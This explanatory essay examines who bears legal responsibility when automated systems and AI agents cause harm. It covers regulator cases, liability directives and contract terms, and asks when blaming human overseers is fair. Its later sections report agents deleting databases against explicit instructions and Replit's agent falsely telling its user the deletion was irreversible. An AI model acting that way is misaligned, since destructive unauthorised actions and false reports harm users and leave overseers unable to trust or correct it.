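Financial regulators usually punish the firm when automated systems fail. If they also punish an individual, it tends to be a senior manager who had the authority to prevent the failure but did too little. In the three cases below, no regulator announced a penalty for the person at the screen.

None of the three involved an AI agent. But banks and brokers have long run software that acts too fast for anyone to follow, and their regulators often require them to record who is responsible for it. The EU AI Act's fines, by contrast, do not apply to an employee who oversees a system.

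| Case | Penalty for the firm | Penalty for a senior manager | Penalty for the person at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, faulty trading software, 2012 | $12 million | None announced | None announced |
| TSB, failed IT migration, 2018 | £48.65 million | £81,620 | None announced |
| Citigroup, mistaken share sale, 2022 | £61.6 million | None announced | None announced |

### Knight Capital

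Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made more than 4 million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes, and the company lost over $460 million. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In the days before the failure, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran the program, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so orders that started the new function on seven servers started the old one on the eighth.

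Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's request. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' 212 requests.

Several people could have noticed the problem. Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen did not display that limit, raised no automatic alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff also could not quickly tell where the position was coming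 from, because the account collected trades from several sources.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Like the operators at Three Mile Island, Knight's staff saw that something was wrong and then made it worse. An investigator could have blamed the technician, the people who ignored the emails or the engineers. The SEC mentioned all of them in its order but did not name or penalise any of them. It said that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" of the installation could have caught the missed server, and it treated the lack of such a procedure as the company's failure.

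The SEC was applying its 2010 market access rule. The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders above pre-set financial limits. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The SEC intended this certification partly to make senior management responsible for reviewing the controls.

Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC called the certificate defective but accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error, which the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, and all believed the company was complying.

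The SEC did not penalize the person whose signature the rule required. It counted the bad certificate as another breach by the company. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay $12 million, and the SEC formally censured it, ordered it not to break the rule again and required it to hire an independent consultant, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, so the agency may have been reluctant to test how far a chief executive's personal responsibility went.

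The $12 million penalty was under 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost in the failure, so it probably didn't change many brokers' behaviour. The order may have mattered more because it showed that the SEC expected firms to have controls that automatically stop trading, instead of a person watching a screen.

### The Citigroup trader

The Citigroup case is closer to the finance clerk's, because someone clicked past a warning. On 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked part of it, but about $1.4 billion of shares were sold on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the rest.

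The trader had seen a pop-up listing 711 warnings, but could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. In 2024 two British regulators fined Citigroup's London broker a total of £61.6 million and announced no penalty for the trader. They criticised the firm for letting the trader override the pop-up so easily and for having no control that would have rejected such an order outright.

A regulator that reasoned the same way about the clerk would ask the property-management firm why an agent could pay a new bank account after a single click. The clerk's case for leniency should be somewhat stronger than the trader's, because the trader made the original mistake and the clerk only failed to catch one.

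### Britain's senior managers regime and TSB

After the financial crisis of 2008, British politicians complained that banks had paid large fines while the people who ran them escaped punishment. In response, Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to most other financial firms. A firm must give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities, and a regulator must approve the manager before they take the job permanently.

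A senior manager is not automatically liable for a failure in their area. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a manager who fails to take the steps reasonably expected of them to prevent a breach or stop it continuing. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with its obligations. A manager who took sensible precautions should be safe from action under either rule, even if a breach still occurred.

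The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found that Carlos Abarca, then chief information officer of the bank TSB, fell short of that standard. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform, which a supplier had built and was to run. The platform had serious problems as soon as it went live. The problems affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in December 2022.

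Four months later the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Abarca as well. In its *Final Notice* (2023) it set the penalty at £116,600 and cut it by 30 per cent, to £81,620, because he settled. The rule he broke also covers outsourced work. Norton Rose Fulbright (2023) says he failed to manage and supervise TSB's outsourcing properly.

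The Bank of England says he did not ensure that TSB kept reassessing whether the supplier was able to do the work, or that TSB obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to operate the platform. It also says he did not think hard enough about whether to investigate further before he told TSB's board that the supplier was ready.

All of this happened before the platform failed. The Prudential Regulation Authority examined his conduct from March 2016 to 22 April 2018, the last day of the migration weekend. By contrast, investigators of the Uber crash had video of the safety driver in the final seconds before the crash. A regulator that starts by examining the preparations is more likely to reach the people who made the important decisions.

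One settled case is weak evidence of how the regime generally works, and regulators have rarely fined senior managers. Abarca's fine was far smaller than the bank's. Still, paying a fine personally and being named in a public notice is a heavy sanction for someone who works in a regulated industry.

### Why a senior manager is not a junior monitor

Abarca relied too much on a supplier's assurances, a mistake similar to the finance clerk's reliance on a green tick. But Abarca had just over two years to question those assurances, and he could have commissioned more tests or told the board that TSB should wait. The clerk had perhaps half a minute for each payment and could only choose whether to click.

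The reasonable-steps test reflects this difference because it depends on what someone in that position could do. For a senior manager with a budget, reasonable steps might include hiring a second reviewer, buying a better system or refusing to use the agent for large payments. For the clerk, they are reading the screen, holding back a payment that looks wrong and telling a manager that three hundred a day is too many.

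Senior managers also accept the responsibility knowingly, and employers usually pay them well for it. But a clerk may become the designated overseer because the firm installed an agent and needed someone to approve its actions.

Junior staff in finance are not immune. Most other employees of British banks must follow basic conduct rules, one of which requires "due skill, care and diligence", and the regulators can fine people who break them. A monitor at a bank who approved payments without looking at them could therefore face a penalty in theory. (The property-management firm is probably not a regulated financial firm, so neither the clerk nor the clerk's managers would come under these rules.)

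### When a compliance officer counts as a supervisor

Each American brokerage firm has a chief compliance officer, who advises it on the rules and checks whether it follows them. Compliance officers have worried for years that regulators would blame them for misconduct by traders they had no power to control.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, addressed that fear in 2022 in Regulatory Notice 22-10. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires firms to set up a system for supervising their staff and business. When FINRA issued the notice, its enforcement chief said that compliance officers play an important role, but that this "does not automatically make them supervisors". Dechert's *Supervisory Liability for CCOs Under FINRA Rule 3110* quotes a passage according to which the firm's president "bears ultimate responsibility" for compliance.

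FINRA will charge a compliance officer under the rule only if the firm gave that person supervisory responsibility and they failed to carry it out reasonably. Even then, according to Dodd Frank Update's *FINRA issues notice on scope of CCO liability*, it weighs aggravating and mitigating factors before deciding whether to bring a charge. Mitigating factors include too little staff, budget or training, too many competing duties, and responsibilities that the firm defined poorly. Raising the problem with the firm's leaders also counts in the officer's favour.

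This is a good answer for people who only advise and fear being scapegoated, but it helps a designated overseer less, because the firm has given that person a supervisory job. Dechert notes that the designation can be implied, so an employee may become a supervisor without a new title. If FINRA's approach applied to the finance clerk, the clerk would probably meet the first condition, and the clerk's protection would depend on the word "reasonably" and on the mitigating factors.

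Those factors closely fit the clerk's situation, but they only guide FINRA's decision on whether to bring a charge, and FINRA keeps its discretion. An employer deciding whether to dismiss the clerk does not have to consider them.

### What regulators said about AI agents in 2026

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, rejects the idea that an AI agent can be responsible for anything. At a Reuters event on 25 September he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). He argued that people do not blame a tool for carrying out its user's instructions. He added that when AI companies claimed to have lost control of a system, the system's records later showed that it had followed instructions.

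That last claim does not fit every case. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke an explicit instruction but, as Brinsa points out, it never exceeded the access people had given it.

Ferguson was talking mainly about companies, and his remarks are not a rule. Some legislatures have gone further and barred defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own. Ferguson has taken a narrower view of designers' liability than his remarks may suggest. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from a case against Rytr, an AI writing service, because he did not think a provider should be liable merely for making a tool that customers could use to deceive people.

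His reasoning puts responsibility on whoever directed the tool, which leaves some risk for overseers, since the clerk who clicked did tell the agent to pay, at least in a literal sense. In practice, the FTC brings cases against companies and sometimes their executives. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly, for example, the FTC's 2023 order bound the chief executive personally as well as the company, and some of its requirements apply to him at future companies.

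FINRA places the responsibility on the firm. In *GenAI*, part of its oversight report for 2026, it suggests that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, how to track and restrict its actions, and where to have a "human in the loop". In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, posted on 27 January, FINRA warned that agents may act beyond their intended scope and authority, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA also told firms in that post that strong supervision might leave them better placed to benefit from agents.

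These are suggestions, and a firm could follow them by making an overworked clerk the human in the loop. Whether the clerk became a supervisor under Rule 3110 would presumably depend, as it does for a compliance officer, on what the firm had asked the clerk to do.

In British auditing, both the firm and a named senior person are responsible. A senior auditor must sign a company's audit report in their own name on the firm's behalf, and the partner in charge is responsible for the quality of the whole audit, including work done with software. The audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, can penalise both. It fined KPMG about £21 million and the lead partner £350,000 over the firm's audits of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018. A partner who used an AI agent to test a client's accounts would still be responsible for the result, but would also choose how much to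 rely on the agent and how many people should check its work.

### What counts as reasonable steps with an agent?

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has said the most about who is accountable for an AI agent. It published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) and Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) both report that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain accountable. Business Quarter adds that this applies whether the firm built the agent or bought it.

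This continued an existing policy. In December 2025, FCA executive Jessica Rusu had said the regulator would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The FCA has chosen to rely on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

It is less clear what a senior manager has to do. In January 2026 a committee of MPs accused the financial authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote in Investment Week (2026) that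 the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

Sheldon Mills reviewed the future of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board and found that no firm wanted to change the regime's model of accountability. In *The Mills Review* (2026), he agrees that the model still applies, but writes that firms and regulators have yet to work out how it operates as systems become more autonomous. He describes people moving from doing tasks themselves to approving what an AI has prepared, and then to observing while it acts within agreed limits. This shift makes responsibility harder to trace, especially when a firm depends on an outside company's model that changes over time.

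A senior manager could then become a moral crumple zone too. In *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?*, Finn, Stringer and Nakvi describe a firm that can point to a manager who is accountable on paper but cannot show what that person knew or questioned. They work for PA Consulting, which sells advice on such problems, but the danger is plausible because a manager who receives only positive summaries of an agent's work has little control over it.

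Finn and colleagues accept that no manager can inspect every decision an agent makes. They would judge managers on whether they understood the agent's purpose and limits well enough to challenge its use, what reports they received, and how they responded to warning signs. They suggest that managers will need automated tools to monitor the agents and refer exceptions to people. This is sensible, given that Knight's monitoring screen gave no alarm.

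The regime could also shift work to people like the clerk. A senior manager who must prove they took reasonable steps has a reason to appoint someone to approve every payment, because the approvals create a clear record. The TSB case suggests that such a record should not be enough. The PRA fined Abarca for not properly testing a supplier's assurances. A manager who cites the clerk's approvals to defend an agent should expect the regulator to ask whether anyone checked that the clerk could carefully review three hundred payments a day.

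## Does a duty to oversee reduce the designer's liability?

A duty to oversee an agent can reduce what its designer pays, depending on where the harm happens and what kind of harm it is. Where each party pays only its own share of a loss, the designer pays less if the overseer was careless. Under the EU's new product liability rules, the designer owes an injured person the full amount even if an overseer at another company was careless too. But those rules do not cover stolen money, so they would not help the client who lost $100,000 to the forged bank details.

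### Four ways an overseer can shield a designer

A duty to oversee reduces the designer's liability most directly through comparative fault, where the designer asks the court to assign as much of the fault as possible to the person who should have stopped the agent. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own percentage, which was 33 per cent for Tesla in *Benavides*. An overseer, like the driver in that case, might not be a defendant, and would then have no lawyer in court to explain the workload. The deployer, as the overseer's employer, usually has to pay the overseer's share, so the cost mostly moves from the designer to the deployer. But the designer makes its case by attacking what the overseer did.

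A designer can also argue that the overseer's failure broke the chain of causation. The law sometimes treats a later act as the only cause of a loss if it was independent and unexpected enough, and the designer then owes nothing. Tesla made a similar argument when it called its driver the sole cause of the crash, and Workday's claim that recruiters decide whom to reject serves a similar purpose. The argument usually fails if the later mistake was foreseeable. A designer would struggle to call a careless click unexpected when the AI Act mentions automation bias. The argument would be stronger if the overseer had deliberately switched off a safeguard.

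A warning can help a designer even before a court divides fault by percentage. If the manual tells customers to check every payment, the designer can say that the agent was safe when used as instructed. American drug makers have a strong form of this defence, because in most states they can meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. A designer might compare the overseer to that doctor, but the clerk had neither a doctor's training nor a doctor's freedom to refuse. American courts also often refuse to accept a warning in place of a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. Holding payments to new accounts until someone confirms them looks like such a design.

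Contracts can shift the cost whatever a court decides about fault. A designer can cap what it owes the deployer, exclude some kinds of loss, and require the deployer to reimburse it if someone else sues (an indemnity). A contract doesn't bind people who never signed it, so the deployer's client could still sue the designer. However, many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties who have no contract with each other, so the client might recover nothing from the designer.

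### What two vendors' contracts say

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what an agent does on their behalf, including its transactions. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give the agent. They must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. They must also monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider.

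JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A customer could therefore find that neither the bank nor the agent's provider accepts responsibility for a mistaken payment.

OpenAI's terms do not define appropriate oversight. That is understandable for a product with so many uses, but it makes any review that missed a problem easy to call inadequate after a loss. The section on agents also places no matching duty on OpenAI to give users the information they need for that oversight. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, the customer is likewise "solely responsible" for using the models' output and for judging whether it is accurate, with human review "as appropriate".

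Anthropic's *Commercial terms* state that the company is not responsible for other firms' features that a customer chooses to use through its services. This could matter if a customer connected an outside email or payment tool. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, part of a database of companies' terms, another clause in Anthropic's contract says that neither side owes the other for indirect losses, such as lost profits or lost data, and limits total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas labels such caps common and counts them at 285 of 352 platforms. It also summarises a clause requiring customers to pay Anthropic's legal costs and damages if a third party's claim arises from the customer's inputs or breach of Anthropic's policies.

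If the designer of the payment agent used the same cap and the property-management firm paid it $1,000 a month, the firm could recover at most $12,000 of the $100,000, even if it proved that the agent was badly designed. A vendor that charges $1,000 a month cannot reasonably insure every payment its customers make. But a cap based on fees is better suited to software whose usual failure is to stop working than to an agent that can lose several years' fees in one transaction.

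Courts do not enforce every such clause. English law, for example, does not let a business exclude its liability for negligently causing death or injury, and many countries have rules against unfair terms in consumer contracts. Businesses get much less protection because the law tends to assume they can negotiate, though a small firm buying an agent from a large vendor usually can't.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

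The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), restricts all four of these defences against some victims. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that the maker was careless.

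Under Article 13, which deals with comparative fault, the maker's liability to the victim stays the same if a defect and a third party's act or omission both caused the damage. When an agent injures a member of the public, the deployer's overseer is normally a third party, so the designer cannot pay the victim less because the overseer should have stepped in. Article 15 prevents the maker from limiting or excluding its liability to the victim by contract.

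A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's instructions, including any warnings, and its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble to the European Union's Directive, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lack of concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A designer who expects a person to read hundreds of prompts a day should therefore expect a court to consider what such a person would really do.

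Article 13 applies only when a defect was one of the causes of the damage, so the designer can still argue that its product played no part in causing it. The Directive makes that argument harder by letting courts presume a causal link between defect and damage in some circumstances, such as when the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect. The designer may then try to rebut the presumption.

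Oversight rules could also increase a designer's liability. Under Article 10 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk that caused the harm. Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires designers to make high-risk systems overseeable, is probably such a requirement, at least where it concerns health and safety. An injured person could then use a misleading control screen as evidence against the designer. This will not matter much until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

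A victim who was also responsible for oversight gets less protection. Article 13 allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the victim, or someone the victim is responsible for, was at fault. A homeowner who ignored a heating agent's alerts could lose part of a claim, and so could a self-employed builder whose employee ignored them. In such cases, the designer could cite terms like OpenAI's to show that the victim knew someone was supposed to be watching, though the terms could not cancel the designer's liability.

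### Who can claim, and for what

The Directive covers only damage suffered by human beings, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. It compensates for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the product itself and anything used exclusively for work;
- the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

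It also covers financial losses that result from such damage, including an injured person's lost pay. Financial loss alone is not on the list, as ActuIA points out, so the client with the missing $100,000 has no claim under the Directive. PocketOS would have no claim either, because it is a company and its database was professional data. A job applicant whom an agent rejected unfairly could not claim for discrimination alone. The Directive therefore excludes much of the harm that office agents can cause, and will matter more for agents that control heating, vehicles or medical equipment.

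Under the Directive, makers are not liable if they never placed the product on the market or put it into service, a defence that could apply to an agent that escapes during testing. They can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A designer might argue this about an agent's strange behaviour, but could hardly argue it about people's tendency to approve too much, which researchers have studied for decades. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity.

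The Directive also treats a deployer as a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use, puts its own brand on one, or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. If the property-management firm did any of these, it could no longer claim to be only a customer. The company that supplies the underlying model may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the agent defective.

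EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and the firm knew of no progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany was among the countries furthest ahead, and Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that its new rules on apps, software and AI start on 9 December. Austria had still not put a government bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

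The delay matters because a victim generally cannot sue a private company directly under an EU directive. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to seek damages from the state for missing the deadline. An Austrian injured by a new agent in January could face an argument about whether software is a product. The old rules continue to apply everywhere to products already on the market. It is less clear when an agent that its designer updates every few weeks becomes a new product.

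### Who pays for a €300,000 injury?

Suppose the property-management firm uses a third agent, first sold in 2027, to run the heating in its buildings. A defect causes the agent to misread a carbon monoxide sensor and restart a faulty boiler. It sends an alert, which the firm's overseer dismisses without reading. A tenant is poisoned and loses €300,000 in earnings and care costs. A court finds the designer 33 per cent responsible, the share the Florida jury gave Tesla, and the overseer 67 per cent. The firm is liable for the overseer's share.

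If each party pays only its own share, the designer owes €99,000 and the firm €201,000. Under the Directive, the designer owes the tenant the whole €300,000 and can then try to recover €201,000 from the firm.

| | Each party pays only its share | Designer owes the whole sum |
|---|---|---|
| What the tenant can claim from the designer | €99,000 | €300,000 |
| Designer's final cost if the firm pays its share | €99,000 | €99,000 |
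| Designer's final cost if the firm cannot pay | €99,000 | €300,000 |
| What the tenant receives if the firm cannot pay | €99,000 | €300,000 |

If the firm is solvent, both systems can lead to the same final division. If it is uninsured and cannot pay, the tenant could go without two-thirds of the compensation under the first system, whereas the Directive puts that risk on the designer. The Directive also spares the tenant from having to sue both the designer and the firm, or to take a position on how careless the firm's overseer was.

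The designer is not guaranteed a right to recover the €201,000 from the firm. Article 14 of the Directive covers claims between makers, importers and others who are liable under it, and a firm that merely uses an agent normally is not liable under it. The designer would have to rely on national law or its contract with the firm. The two companies might then spend years arguing about the overseer's conduct, even though the overseer's mistake does not affect the tenant's claim under the Directive.

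An indemnity could undo much of the Directive's effect on the designer. Article 15 protects the injured person, but does not stop two companies from agreeing that one will reimburse the other. If the firm had promised to cover all claims arising from its use of the agent, and national law enforced the promise, the designer could try to recover the full €300,000. The tenant would still receive the money, but the designer would have little financial reason to fix the agent unless its customers went bankrupt and could not reimburse it.

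### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California has restricted a different excuse by barring defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It applies to designers and deployers, and seemingly to an overseer sued personally for using the system.

Lawmakers were mostly guarding against future cases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no example of such a defence succeeding and cited Air Canada's failed attempt to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity. A group that supported the bill accepted that it would not make a victim's case easier to prove.

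Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an automated system. They were particularly concerned about evidence of causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The current law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), expressly allows all three, including evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity".

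That exception leaves an overseer exposed to blame. The designer of the payment agent could not argue in a California court that the agent had decided on its own to trust a forged email, but it could argue that the clerk should have caught the forgery. AB 316 may even make designers a little more likely to blame the clerk, since they can no longer blame the agent. The clerk could still present evidence that they had no realistic chance to prevent the loss, since that evidence concerns causation rather than the agent's autonomy.

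How much a designer would save by blaming the overseer depends on the type of loss. California generally lets a victim collect all economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, from any liable defendant, but each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. A Californian with the tenant's injuries could therefore collect the full cost of care and lost earnings from the designer, much as under the EU Directive.

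### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for victims whose claims rely on someone's negligence instead of a defective product. It would have left national negligence rules in place but helped victims prove their claims, which can be very difficult when an AI system comes between a person's carelessness and the harm.

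Its main tool was a presumption of causation. A victim had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had led to the damage. The court would then presume that the breach had caused the output, and the defendant could try to prove otherwise. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives the example of a company that delivers packages by drone and ignores the instructions for use.

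For high-risk systems, a deployer's failure to oversee would have counted as a breach of this kind. The Council of the EU (2024) circulated a version updated to match the final AI Act, under which a victim could rely on the deployer's failure to follow the instructions, monitor the system or suspend it when necessary. The fault of anyone whose behaviour the defendant was responsible for also counted, so an overseer's carelessness would have helped a victim sue the firm.

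The list left out the deployer's duty to assign trained, competent people with enough authority and support. A victim could still have argued that bad staffing broke some other duty of care, but the draft made it easier to show that nobody stopped the system than that the firm had given one person an impossible job. The list did include a designer's failure to build a system that people could oversee effectively. The same accident could therefore have produced a presumption against both the designer and the deployer.

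The draft also excluded cases in which the AI only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision that caused the harm, on the reasoning that a court can trace such harm to the person easily enough. A firm whose recruitment agent only recommends rejections could have used this as a loophole by saying that its HR officer made every decision, even if the officer confirmed hundreds an hour. Adding a person to click "confirm" might have deprived victims of the presumption, although a court could have found the officer's role too small to count as an assessment.

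Another provision would have let courts order designers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty in question, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*. This would have helped victims obtain logs and perhaps staffing records. An overseer could have benefited indirectly if the records showed how much work the firm had assigned them.

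In February 2025 the Commission said it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew it that October (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Victims whose losses the Product Liability Directive does not cover must therefore prove negligence under ordinary national rules.

Some politicians want the withdrawn proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 in which Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, asked for a law that also covers the development and testing of AI, which the Product Liability Directive may not cover. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set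 of rules. But the AI Act mainly provides for fines, which go to the state, so it does little to compensate people who are harmed.

### Should the deployer or the designer pay?

One argument for making deployers pay for losses is that they control how the agent is used. The property-management firm chose to let an agent pay bills, gave it access to the bank account and set the clerk's workload. The designer may not know which customers use its agent to transfer $100,000 and which use it to buy office stationery. The firm also keeps the savings from employing fewer people. If the designer had to cover every loss, the firm would have less reason to hire a second clerk or limit what the agent can spend.

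Designers decide what an overseer can see and stop. The clerk's firm could not redesign the green ticks or make the agent explain where it had found an account number. A designer can also learn from failures at all its customers, while each customer sees only its own. If a thousand firms use the same agent, one change to how it handles new bank details protects all of them and probably costs much less than a thousand extra clerks. The designer can spread the cost of any remaining losses across its customers through its prices.

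The main objection is that a designer cannot foresee everything customers will do with a general tool. Heavy liability might lead designers to raise prices or remove useful functions, and small designers might leave the market. This is a fair reason to excuse designers for failures in unusual uses they warned against, but a weaker reason to excuse failures when customers use the agent exactly as the marketing suggests.

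In *Liability for AI Agents*, Maarten Herbosch (2025), a law professor at KU Leuven, analyses the economic effects of different liability rules, including for agents under partial human supervision. He thinks existing law can mostly handle AI agents, and argues for specific changes instead of a new system. One is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a maker is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every possible care, so this would put more of the cost on designers. He also warns that the rules must suit victims with very different degrees of control, from a driver who chooses a self-driving car to a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI.

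Courts would still need a way to divide responsibility between the companies. Mukherjee and Chang suggest mapping how each person's and company's decisions contributed to the harm, and examining the agent's safety features as evidence of how much care people took. Such a map would make it harder to leave out the decisions that came before the clerk's click, though it would not by itself determine each party's percentage of responsibility.

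It is probably most sensible to let victims collect from either company and then divide the cost according to what each could have changed. If the designer offered a setting that held payments to new accounts and the firm switched it off to save time, the firm should bear most of the loss. If the agent had no such setting, the designer should bear most of it, even if its contract required the firm to provide appropriate oversight.

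## When is it fair to blame the overseer, and what would make it fairer?

It is fair to blame an overseer who could have prevented a harm, knew or should have known that it was likely, and let it happen anyway. Philosophers usually call the first two conditions control and knowledge. The finance clerk who approved the forged bank details met each only in part. The clerk could refuse any one payment but not check all three hundred properly, and the screen showed the new account number without drawing attention to it. The most useful reforms would change the job itself, because an overseer with a workable job is less likely to fail and easier to judge fairly.

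### Three overseers

Suppose the payment agent had stopped at the forged details, held the payment, and shown a red warning that the supplier's account had changed that morning. Suppose too that the clerk clicked past it, though it was the only such warning that week. This clerk had control and knowledge and deserves blame, even if the designer deserves some too for letting the agent take bank details from an email. The warning's rarity matters because ignoring one is a much more ordinary mistake for a clerk who sees forty a day, nearly all false. The operators at Three Mile Island also had many warnings to deal with, facing more than 100 alarms.

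An overseer who had no time to act lacked control, however much they knew. Jer Crane was watching when an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, and it would make no sense to blame him for failing to stop it. It makes more sense to ask why he left a powerful token where the agent could find it, since he had plenty of time to make that decision. Medsker and Virmani (2026) write in *The accountability vacuum* that no human could have prevented the outage involving Amazon's agent Kiro. That may be true of the engineer once Kiro had started, but whoever set the engineer's permissions could have prevented it.

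Medsker and Virmani also describe a case in which the agent gave its overseer false information. In 2025 Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent and had told it not to touch live data. It wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then told him that he could not undo the deletion. He recovered the data anyway. If he had believed the agent and given up, he would have had a reasonable excuse, at least the first time.

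The hardest case is an overseer who accepts a role they know they cannot perform. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car, but is still to blame if they set off knowing they were exhausted. Similarly, a senior engineer who agrees to approve every AI-assisted change, knowing that she can read only a tenth of them, lets her colleagues believe that someone is checking. How much blame she deserves depends on what she would have lost by refusing and whether she told anyone. If she took a pay rise and told no one, she deserves a lot of blame. A clerk whose manager added the approvals to their job deserves much less, and very little if the clerk objected and the manager told them to carry on. A manager who assigns a job knowing that nobody can do it is at least as much at fault as the person who takes it.

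### Why hold overseers responsible at all?

People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to take more care over it. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues provides some evidence for this, since some managers took less responsibility for an "AI employee's" work and also found fewer of its errors. Holding a person responsible also helps victims, because a client who has lost $100,000 wants an explanation from a person.

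The philosophical version of this argument concerns responsibility gaps. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can control or predict a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for everything it does. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided the problem into four gaps, which concern who is culpable, who owes an explanation to the people affected, who owes one to the public, and whether anyone feels obliged to prevent harm. An overseer can help close the last three without being culpable.

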